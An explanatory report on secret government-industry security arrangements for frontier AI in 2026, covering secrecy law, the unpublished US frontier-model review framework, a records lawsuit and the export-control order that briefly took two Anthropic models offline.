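# Secret state-industry security partnerships and democratic oversight of frontier AI

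## What a secret security partnership is and who is meant to check it

A security partnership is a standing arrangement in which a company gives a state access, information or technical help for security purposes, by agreement or under orders. In 2026 the most contested ones concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments want to examine these models before public release, hear from developers about attacks and weaknesses, and stop rivals from stealing the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that in effect are the model. Companies want classified intelligence about threats, defence contracts, and legal cover for sharing what they know, all of which only a state can give. In the United States, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409,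 set up a voluntary procedure for early government access. The White House planned to show the finished rules only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

### What can be secret

"Secret partnership" is a loose phrase, because officials and companies can hide some parts of an arrangement while the rest is public knowledge. Five parts are worth keeping separate:

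- its existence, meaning whether there is any arrangement at all
- its rules, such as what the company must hand over and what the state may do with it
- its participants, on both sides, including anyone who gets special access
- its results, for instance what a test found or what an agency did with the data
- its legal basis, meaning the statute or power the government relies on and its lawyers' reading of it

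Hiding a test result may keep attackers from learning a method that works. Knowing which statute an agency relies on seems much less useful to an attacker, but citizens who don't know it cannot tell what their government thinks it is allowed to do. The first principle for reform in *Secret Law* (2018), an article from Georgetown's law school, is that there should be no secrets about the scope of secret law. Under that principle, people might be unable to read a rule, but they would know that it exists and roughly what it covers.

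### Deep and shallow secrets

In 1988, the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished between shallow secrets, which people know exist, and deep secrets, whose existence they don't suspect. An employee who knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her, but not what anyone said there, faces a shallow secret and can ask about it. If she has no idea that the meeting happened, the secret is deep, and it will never occur to her to ask.

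The legal scholar David Pozen, in *Deep Secrecy* (2010), applied the idea to governments. A state contains many groups of people who know different amounts, so he treats depth as a matter of degree. He measures it by how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. His running example is a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials know, they have similar training and loyalties. If a few Justice Department lawyers are also told, the plot may well be abandoned, because the law forbids assassination and their main job is to enforce the law. The secret is then shallower, even though the public still knows nothing, because people with a different duty can object.

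The answer also depends on how broadly one describes the secret. Everyone knows that governments take an interest in powerful AI, so under a description that broad, hardly anything an agency does with a model would be a complete surprise. Pozen has no general solution to this problem, but suggests asking what people had notice of and what they could reasonably expect.

He finds many good reasons for governments to keep secrets but far fewer for keeping deep ones. His remedies would not reveal what the secrets contain. According to the National Security Archive's summary, *what is deep secrecy* (2010), officials would disclose secret activities in general terms, and other branches and agencies would oversee them where possible. Shallow secrets can also do harm, because knowing that a file exists is of little use to someone if no court will let them read it. Jenny-Brooke Condon, a law professor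 at Seton Hall, thinks scholars have neglected the problem of shallow secrets that conceal illegal or possibly illegal government conduct.

Pozen expects that few people outside government will know most state secrets. In a security partnership, at least one company always knows something. Its engineers and lawyers are a different sort of people from intelligence officers, so by his measures the secret should be shallower. Whether that helps anyone depends on what the company may do with its knowledge. If a firm is under a legal order to keep quiet, or profits well from the arrangement, more people may know the secret without any of them being likely to object.

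### What accountability means

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a single journalist. The consequences can be a fine, a prosecution or a ruined reputation. Bovens counts ombudsmen and audit offices as forums even if they cannot punish anyone, because a parliament can act on what they find.

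By this definition, transparency is not enough, because an agency that publishes a document has not been held to account if no particular body examines it. The forum can be private. A committee that meets behind closed doors qualifies if it reads the agency's files and can cut off its funding. A briefing at which officials present finished rules to companies qualifies only if the officials owe the companies a justification and stand to lose something if it is a bad one, however hard the companies' questions are.

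A partnership also has two actors. When an agency tests a company's model, the company is at least a little accountable to the agency, but someone else has to hold the agency to account.

### How secrecy works in US law

The United States government formally keeps information secret by classifying it. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with delegated authority may classify information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include intelligence methods, cryptology, scientific matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. There are three levels: "Confidential" for damage, "Secret"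 for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage. Only people with a clearance and a need to know may read the material.

A company's private research is not classified simply because it is dangerous. If a government contractor produces information that it thinks should be classified, it must protect the information and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

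Under the order, officials may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition, nor may they classify it if there is significant doubt about the need to. They must set an end date, usually no more than 10 years away and at most 25, with exceptions for human sources and weapon designs. Only people with authorised access to the information can use the order's procedure for challenging a classification, which allows an appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. Agencies can classify documents after someone has requested them, but a senior official must take part in or direct the decision on each one.

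These limits do not apply to information that officials withhold from the public without formally classifying it. For such information, the order does not require a named official, an account of the damage or an end date.

Anyone can request either kind of document from a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The act does not cover a company's own files, so a requester can get the company's records of a partnership this way only if an agency holds copies. Agencies can withhold records under nine exemptions. When a requester sues, the agency has to justify its refusals to the court in a Vaughn index, named after *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 appeals court decision. The index describes each withheld record and gives the exemption the agency relies on. The agency must also release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

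A recent index shows how the exemptions work together. On 30 October 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director answered a lawsuit by the non-profit Protect Democracy over the framework for early access to AI models. The office had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

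| Exemption | What it protects | Records withheld in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Properly classified information | The framework's text; messages to AI labs identifying "trusted partners", the organisations with early access |
| 3 | Information that another statute keeps confidential | The same records, under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information | The messages identifying trusted partners, which the government says derive from customer lists |
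| 5 | Privileged communications, including internal deliberation and legal advice | The framework's text; a draft executive order concerning its legal authority |

The government thus withheld the rules, the participants and the legal basis on partly different grounds, and a judge could accept one ground and reject another. Although the government refused to release any of the records, outsiders learned from the index that the framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July 2026, and that officials had identified trusted partners in 28 separate records. An agency that wants to conceal even this much can sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that records exist. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, and it is the closest thing to protection for a deep secret under FOIA.

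People who sue over a secret programme's conduct, rather than its paperwork, may face the state secrets privilege. This lets the government keep evidence out of court because disclosure would harm national security. The Supreme Court set the terms in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after the widows of three civilians killed in an Air Force bomber crash asked for the accident report. The head of the department must personally consider the matter and make the claim, and the judge decides whether there is a reasonable danger of harm. In *Reynolds*, the justices accepted the claim without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, contained evidence of poor maintenance and, on most readings, little about the secret equipment on board. If a case cannot go on without the privileged evidence, the judge may dismiss it.

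### The possible overseers

Six kinds of overseer come up repeatedly in disputes over secret programmes. They differ most in what they can read and what they can do after reading it.

| Overseer | Access to secret material | Power to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legislature | Members of the relevant committees and cleared staff, often only what the executive chooses to show them | Money, new laws, hearings |
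| Court | A judge can read documents in private | Binding orders, but only once someone with standing has sued |
| Inspector general | Broad, inside one agency | Reports and recommendations to the agency's head and to Congress |
| Watchdog board | Broad, within a subject that the law defines | Reports and recommendations |
| Press | Leaks, court filings and official releases | Publicity |
| Outside researchers | Released products and published documents | Published findings |

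The overseers with the best access mostly cannot publish what they find, and those who can publish have little information to work from. Secret work therefore gets the least independent scrutiny, meaning examination by people who depend on neither the company nor the agency and may publish their findings. The legislature is only a partial exception. In October 2026, Democrats were still asking the administration for answers about a framework that participating companies had already discussed with officials, as Gold reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026).

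### The arguments for and against secrecy

The strongest argument for secrecy starts with the tests of a model's hacking ability. Anyone who can read a test can see what it leaves out, so attackers can concentrate on the gaps, and a developer who wants a particular result can train a model to produce it. Secrecy also makes companies more willing to talk, because a firm that reports a flaw in public risks lawsuits and shows attackers where to look before there is a fix. The 2015 cybersecurity act protects companies that share threat information from liability and disclosure, but those protections were due to expire on 30 September 2026. Protect Democracy was suing for disclosure, yet its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) quotes a senior official as saying that without these protections the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws was "fundamentally challenged".

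These are good reasons to keep test contents and unfixed flaws secret. They lose force once the patch is out, and they do little to justify hiding a programme's legal basis or the criteria officials use to pick participants.

The main argument against secrecy is that mistakes persist when the people who would notice them cannot look. If officials set the threshold for a dangerous model in the wrong place, an outside researcher who has not seen it cannot tell them so. Favouritism is just as hard to correct. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called trusted-partner status possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", and outsiders do not know how to get it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that the large companies that have read the rules gain an edge over those that haven't, including open-source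 developers. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) goes further and accuses the administration of playing companies off against each other and of retaliating against AI firms. That is a litigant's accusation, but the argument against secrecy does not depend on it. When nobody can read the criteria, a rejected company cannot tell whether officials turned it down for good reasons or out of spite.

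### Five questions for each case

Wiretapping laws, encryption controls and AI testing agreements have little technology in common. The same five questions make them comparable:

1. What was secret: the existence of the partnership, its rules, its participants, its results or its legal basis?
2. Who knew, both inside the government and outside it?
3. Who could refuse or object, and at what cost to themselves?
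4. How did the facts come out: through official disclosure, a lawsuit, a leak or technical detective work?
5. What changed afterwards, in law or in practice?

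## The unpublished US framework for reviewing frontier models

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order is public, and most of what outsiders can say with confidence about early government access to frontier models comes from its third section, which is about a page long. In it, Trump gave the Treasury, the Department of War (formerly Defense) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to produce a classified test of AI models and a voluntary framework for companies to submit models for review.

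### What the order provides

Section 3(a) requires officials to build a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities", which largely means how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. That phrase could refer to setting the threshold, judging a particular model, or both, though the usual reading is that the director designates individual models. Officials may share the assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", and the word "researchers" is the only part of the section that might allow someone to examine the test independently.

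Under the framework in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The developer and the government together choose which trusted partners will get the model early. This early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but the order gives no criteria for choosing the partners. Section 3(c) rules out reading any of this as authority for mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

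The 30 days in the order run up to the date when the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the drafters counted the government as a trusted partner. The order sets no date for the public release. If a developer gives officials a model on 1 March and sends it to trusted partners on 31 March, the public might get it a day later or in July, because the order doesn't limit how long the partner stage lasts. News reports often wrongly describe the framework as a review of up to 30 days before public release. For example, Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, wrote that AI labs had "up to 30 days" to submit models before their public release.

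The mistake may have started with the White House's own fact sheet, which 高 (2026), a Chinese business reporter, summarised in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* as giving the government and trusted partners up to 30 days' access before public release. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) differs again, describing the government's access as exclusive, a word the order does not use.

### Whether a developer can avoid designation

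A developer can decline to take part, since the framework is voluntary and the order contains no penalty for staying out. On the text alone, though, it probably can't refuse to have its model designated as covered. Section 3(b) lets a company ask whether its model is covered, but section 3(a) doesn't require the NSA director to wait for that request, and the company has no veto or appeal. Another clause denies everyone any right to enforce the order against the government in court. The NSA would struggle to test an unreleased model that the developer refused to hand over, but after release it could test the model much as any customer could.

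The label has little legal effect by itself because the order attaches no duty to it. Outside section 3, the label appears only in an instruction to help agencies, state and local authorities, and infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals and community banks access security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

The pressure to cooperate comes from the government's other powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline, so developers knew that officials could act against a company outside any voluntary scheme. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that industry executives thought it risky to skip the review, particularly if safety concerns came up later. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's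 Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told 高 that the arrangement was in substance "soft compliance". In her view, once the White House decides that a model threatens national security, its developer cannot realistically refuse.

### How officials finished the framework and who saw it

On 3 August a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline" of 1 August. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the White House would not disclose what was in the final version, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The official also said the administration was not going to "broadcast them to everyone" just because "things are unclassified", a remark that became important later when the government went to court.

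The next day, staff from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, went through the framework with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Accounts differ on how open the meeting was. Forlini's sources mentioned a variety of smaller companies, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework.

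They also differ on whether the text was final. Nolan reported that the companies agreed to the arrangement. Forlini called the document a "current draft" and wrote that attendees had suggested another event, perhaps to continue discussing it.

Allied governments also seem to have been outside the framework. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond.

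### What leaked

Within a day, people briefed on the meeting had described parts of the framework to reporters. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* obtained a definition under which a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" is clearly defined. The Wall Street Journal's sources tied the definition more closely to performance on hacking benchmarks, as the order does. They thought that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to deal with the administration, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not. Both versions add a closed-source condition to the order, which has nothing about how a developer distributes its model.

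Officials from several offices will carry out the reviews, with no single agency in charge. They will keep submitted models in high-security environments and log in detail who uses them. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff. Having to stop using its best model internally during the review would be a striking concession for a company. But the sentence may well refer to government employees, since the order requires insider-risk protections for the government's access, and storage rules and access logs are the usual way to provide them. Because the framework's text is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell which employees it restricts.

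Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. That spares the government from testing a model that will soon change, but it leaves little time to fix serious problems. It also doesn't cover models that a company uses internally and has no plans to release. This gap matters because an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in July's break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

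The most disputed leak concerned open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. According to Axios, the framework excludes these models and disclaims any restriction on them after release. A developer whose model would otherwise qualify could therefore avoid review by publishing the weights, the only form of release that nobody can reverse. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) points out that users can also remove an open model's safeguards. The argument for the exclusion is partly practical, because the most capable open models come from Chinese companies. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), thought a framework built on voluntary cooperation would never suit them.

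The exclusion of open models may not have lasted. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies at the meeting that they were considering adding open models. On 13 August PYMNTS, relying on a WIRED report, wrote that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. The administration has published no revised text. The only version known from court papers is dated 31 July, before these reports, but a later version might not have turned up because Protect Democracy had asked only for the text finished by 1 August. The exclusion is well supported as a description of the July text, but it is unclear whether it was still the policy in December.

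### GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws

The order also created a second programme whose terms are just as obscure. Section 2(d) told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry and the operators of critical infrastructure. AI models can now find software flaws faster than people can fix them, and companies that scan the same software separately may overwhelm its maintainers with duplicate reports. The clearinghouse is supposed to divide up the scanning, check that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches.

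The White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE. It was already taking in and ranking flaws from several industries, according to the press release quoted in Protect Democracy's complaint. The White House named no participating company, terms of participation or legal authority for the programme.

GOLD EAGLE depends on the liability protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. These lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, and Congress has since extended them twice, most recently to 30 September 2026. On 8 August the Senate passed a spending bill that would extend them to 11 December. The House had passed its own bill without an extension, and the two chambers had not resolved the difference when Protect Democracy sued on 1 September.

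The clearinghouse would still be legal if the shield expired, because the act protects companies that share information and, as Protect Democracy's lawyers point out, does not authorise anyone to set up a clearinghouse. But companies would have more reason to keep quiet about flaws. Legislators therefore had to decide whether to renew legal protection for a programme whose terms the administration had not published. The deadline gave Congress some leverage, because members could have made renewal conditional on seeing the terms. They cannot do that with the review framework, which requires no action by Congress.

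### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On 7 August, three days after the meeting with companies, Protect Democracy sent nearly identical records requests to the National Cyber Director's office, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) gave the agencies 20 business days to hand over the framework's complete text and other records. The group also asked for expedited processing, which FOIA allows when there is an urgent need to inform the public. An agency must decide whether to expedite a request within ten days.

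The cyber director's office answered on the tenth day. It said it would miss the 20-day deadline because it had "limited resources" for finding and reviewing the documents, according to Protect Democracy's declaration to the court (2026). The science office wanted the request delivered another way. The Treasury and the export-control bureau did not answer in time.

On 1 September the group sued in the federal court in Washington and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that takes effect before the case is decided. It argued that the information would soon be out of date because each new model meant another round of secret decisions under the framework. It also filed statements from people who said they needed the records now. In one, which Protect Democracy (2026) submitted for Legion, a business that builds on frontier models, the company said it could not plan around rules it could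 not read. Its managers did not know whether a model they relied on had been reviewed, or whether officials might suspend it without notice.

The science office responded quickly to the lawsuit, producing 132 almost entirely redacted pages by mid-September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

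On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request from six categories of records to four: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE participation terms that AI companies had received, documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement between the parties that month. On 30 October the government nevertheless withheld all 30 records it had found.

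Protect Democracy posted the government's letter and the accompanying index, whose short descriptions are more informative than the 132 redacted pages. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) goes through them record by record. The framework's full title is "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The only record the government offered on the programmes' legal authority is a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, nine days before the order was signed. If the search was complete, the four agencies have no later document setting out which law lets them run either programme, or none they thought matched the request.

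The index has no entry described as GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation. The terms may not exist in writing, or another agency may hold them.

The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are emails and one Commerce Department letter telling AI labs which trusted partners had clearance for early access. They run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were picking partners five weeks before they finished the framework meant to govern those choices. This fits with OpenAI limiting the first release of GPT-5.6 in late June to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Officials approved access for them one by one, according to 高.

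The government says it is withholding the 28 records because the partners' names come from confidential customer lists submitted to the cyber director's office. This suggests that a lab sends in a list of customers and officials reply with the names they have cleared. If so, an organisation that is not already a lab's customer may have no way to be considered as a partner. That would exclude many of the volunteers who maintain widely used open-source software, although they are among the people best placed to fix the flaws that a new model finds.

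### From unclassified to classified

The government withheld the framework and the 28 messages partly under Exemption 1, which covers properly classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the White House official's remark of 3 August.

The official may have been speaking loosely. The remark was about unclassified "things" in general, and someone could already have classified the framework. In that case, officials should have shown it on 4 August only to people with security clearances, but no account of the meeting mentions such a restriction. Similarly, if the 28 messages were classified when officials sent them, each recipient at an AI lab needed a clearance and a secure way to receive them.

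Alternatively, only part of the framework may be classified, such as a passage on the threshold. The government would then have to release the rest, but it maintains that the 60 pages contain no passage it can release separately. That is hard to believe, because the framework reportedly includes a disclaimer about open models, and an attacker would learn nothing from reading it.

Or officials may have classified the records after the request arrived. The rules allow this only with a senior official's involvement, so the government should be able to name that person and give a date. The letter does not settle the matter. In it, the government warns of "grave damage to national security", which falls between the standards for Secret ("serious") and Top Secret ("exceptionally grave").

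The other exemptions also have problems. For Exemption 3, the government relies on the 2015 cybersecurity act, which may well cover a customer list that a lab submitted for security reasons. But it is less clear why the act would cover rules that officials wrote themselves.

A draft executive order containing lawyers' advice is a standard example of what Exemption 5 protects, but a finished framework is not. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed his own request in August and told Mitchell that final agency decisions like this one are "textbook public records". A government spokesman had called the framework complete, which would weaken any government argument that it is still changing.

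The judge in a FOIA case reviews the agency's refusal afresh and reads the exemptions narrowly, according to a federal ruling from Colorado published by the U.S. Courts. Judges still tend to give weight to sworn statements about harm to national security, so the government could win on Exemption 1 if an official swears that the records were properly classified. The judge can also read the records in private, which would be quick because there are 60 pages. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of the exemptions.

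### The case for publication and the case against

Outside court, the administration has given few reasons for its secrecy. Mitchell's sources mentioned national security and the fact that the document is still changing. The second reason is weak, because agencies often publish drafts and interim rules, and outside comments are most useful while a text can still change. A date and a version number would remove most of the risk that an unfinished document could embarrass its authors or mislead companies that rely on it.

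Opposition came from both parties and from people who disagree about how much regulation AI needs. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that in September more than two dozen organisations sent a letter asking the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules for AI, led the effort with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. The signatories included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right, and Public Citizen and Free Press on the left. They argued that secrecy could entrench the largest labs and leave open-source companies uninformed, and that Congress should be involved.

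People who want strong oversight object that a secret rulebook cannot reassure the public, and that no one can check whether companies follow it. People who fear overregulation worry about how much discretion it gives officials. Adam Thierer of R Street told Nolan that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors, more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. Because officials have published no criteria, they can treat similar companies differently without either group knowing.

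Five Democratic senators had written to the White House before the August meeting. They asked what standards officials used to evaluate models and questioned the basis for the export limits on Anthropic, according to 高. They also wanted Congress to legislate, so that companies would have clear rules instead of shifting instructions from the White House. Publishing the framework would address only some of the senators' concerns, since the administration could rewrite it the next day. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, went further by co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would give oversight of frontier AI to a civilian agency.

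The framework excludes open models, which spares many smaller developers a review and could help them catch up with the leaders. But some told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that the government had examined, and that they did not know whether they could choose to submit an open model. Publishing the eligibility rules would at least clear up whether they can.

Hardly anyone in this dispute is demanding to see the test itself. Protect Democracy's complaint expressly excludes classified benchmarks and thresholds. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank friendly to new technology, told Mitchell there "may be good reasons to classify the benchmark", but he saw no good reason to hide how the programme works. Theresa Payton, a White House chief information officer under George W. Bush, thought the government could have both security and transparency.

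### What officials could publish

The order supports Chilson's distinction because it classifies the benchmarking process but does not require the framework to be classified. Sorting the programme's parts by what an attacker could do with each gives a similar result.

| Part of the programme | Who has it now | Main risk of publishing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test questions and detailed results | NSA and other agencies; developers "as appropriate" | Attackers learn what the test misses, and developers can train models to it |
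| Threshold for a covered model | The same | A developer could hold a model's score just below the line |
| Unfixed software flaws sent to GOLD EAGLE | The clearinghouse and some participants | Attackers could use them at once |
| Names of trusted partners | Officials and AI labs | Thieves learn where to find an unreleased model; rivals learn who a lab's customers are |
| Rules for storing and accessing submitted models | Officials and participating companies | Small, if officials leave out locations and technical details |
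| Procedure for asking whether a model is covered | Officials and participating companies | Little |
| Criteria for choosing trusted partners | Officials, perhaps AI labs | Little, though applicants could tailor their applications |
| GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation | Officials and participating companies | Little |
| Legal authority for both programmes | Government lawyers | None for security; the government might face more lawsuits |

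Whether to publish the partners' names is the hardest question. A regional bank with early access to a powerful hacking model is an attractive target for anyone who wants to steal the model, and its security is probably worse than the lab's. But early access is also a commercial advantage, so outsiders would need the names to spot favouritism. Officials could avoid much of this conflict by publishing the number of partners by industry and country while a model is restricted, then naming the partners once it is on general sale and there is little left to steal. They could leave out any partner that showed a specific reason for staying anonymous.

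## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the version for general use, had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work. By Friday night both were offline worldwide, although the government had ordered Anthropic only to keep them from foreign nationals.

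### From a phone call to a worldwide shutdown

On Thursday evening Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official told Axios that the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

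A source at Anthropic described a much shorter exchange, in which officials called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and mentioned a "national security threat" without explaining it. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) has the same detail from a source familiar with Anthropic, possibly the same person. The White House gave a different account, reported by the South Korean outlet Digital Today, in which export controls were a last resort and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had personally warned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he was making the wrong decision.

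The 90-minute deadline expired at 2:30 p.m., before the written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Until the order came, Anthropic faced a demand with no known legal force, and it kept the models online.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

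The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so blocking access from other countries would not have been enough. Someone on a work visa counts as a foreign national, but a permanent resident does not, and an AI company normally doesn't know its users' immigration status. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would comply but called the dispute a misunderstanding.

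### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter lifting the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an "Annex A" and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The requirement still applied to Fable 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change Annex A "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

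Anthropic said only that the approved organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. The annex may be among the records the government refused to release in October, since those included a Commerce Department letter about trusted partners.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days. He announced the withdrawal in a post on X, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

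### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the same day as Lutnick's second letter. The company had shown officials the model and its release plans beforehand. At their request, it limited the initial release to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" towards wider release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, opened his announcement with "Bad news", because OpenAI had planned to let everyone use the model that day.

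On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, 12 days after the preview began. Nobody has reported a legal order to OpenAI. The company agreed to a request from officials and then waited for their approval.

### How export law allows a private order

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main US statute on exports of products with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually controls a product by putting it on a public list. It can also use an "is informed" letter to notify a single company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. BIS had earlier used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

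Lutnick cited two sources of authority. The first is a regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds that the models' reported capabilities give this concern a factual basis, but it finds no precedent for using the regulation to cover every foreigner in every country.

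The second is 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), the part of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. It expressly mentions informing a person that a licence is required, so a letter is a proper way to use it. But it applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the action had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). That may be true of the letter, but it doesn't explain when anyone identified these models, or this type of model, in the way the statute describes.

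Using a model over the internet may not be an export at all, because the user sends text and gets text back while the weights stay on the company's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software as outside its control. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the law doesn't already cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, that foreign labs can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. The essay finds this reply weak because people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the country exempt finished programs.

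The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested another possible legal basis for the order. Export rules define technology as information necessary for developing or using controlled items, so a model's answers about building cyberweapons might count as technology. That theory would support controls on dangerous answers, but Lutnick's letter covered the whole model, including harmless uses such as help with spreadsheets.

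The 2018 act is also why so little of this had to happen in public. Section 4821 of title 50 exempts the government's functions under the act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so agencies don't have to publish proposed rules and take comments, and companies lose the usual right to challenge an agency's decision in court. A company therefore can't ask a judge to overturn an export decision as "arbitrary and capricious", the standard complaint against a badly reasoned decision. Under older export laws with a similar exemption, courts still heard claims that officials had violated the Constitution or exceeded their statutory powers.

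Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, used that opening to sue on 23 June, arguing among other things that the directive went beyond what the statute allows. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left a judge with much less to decide.

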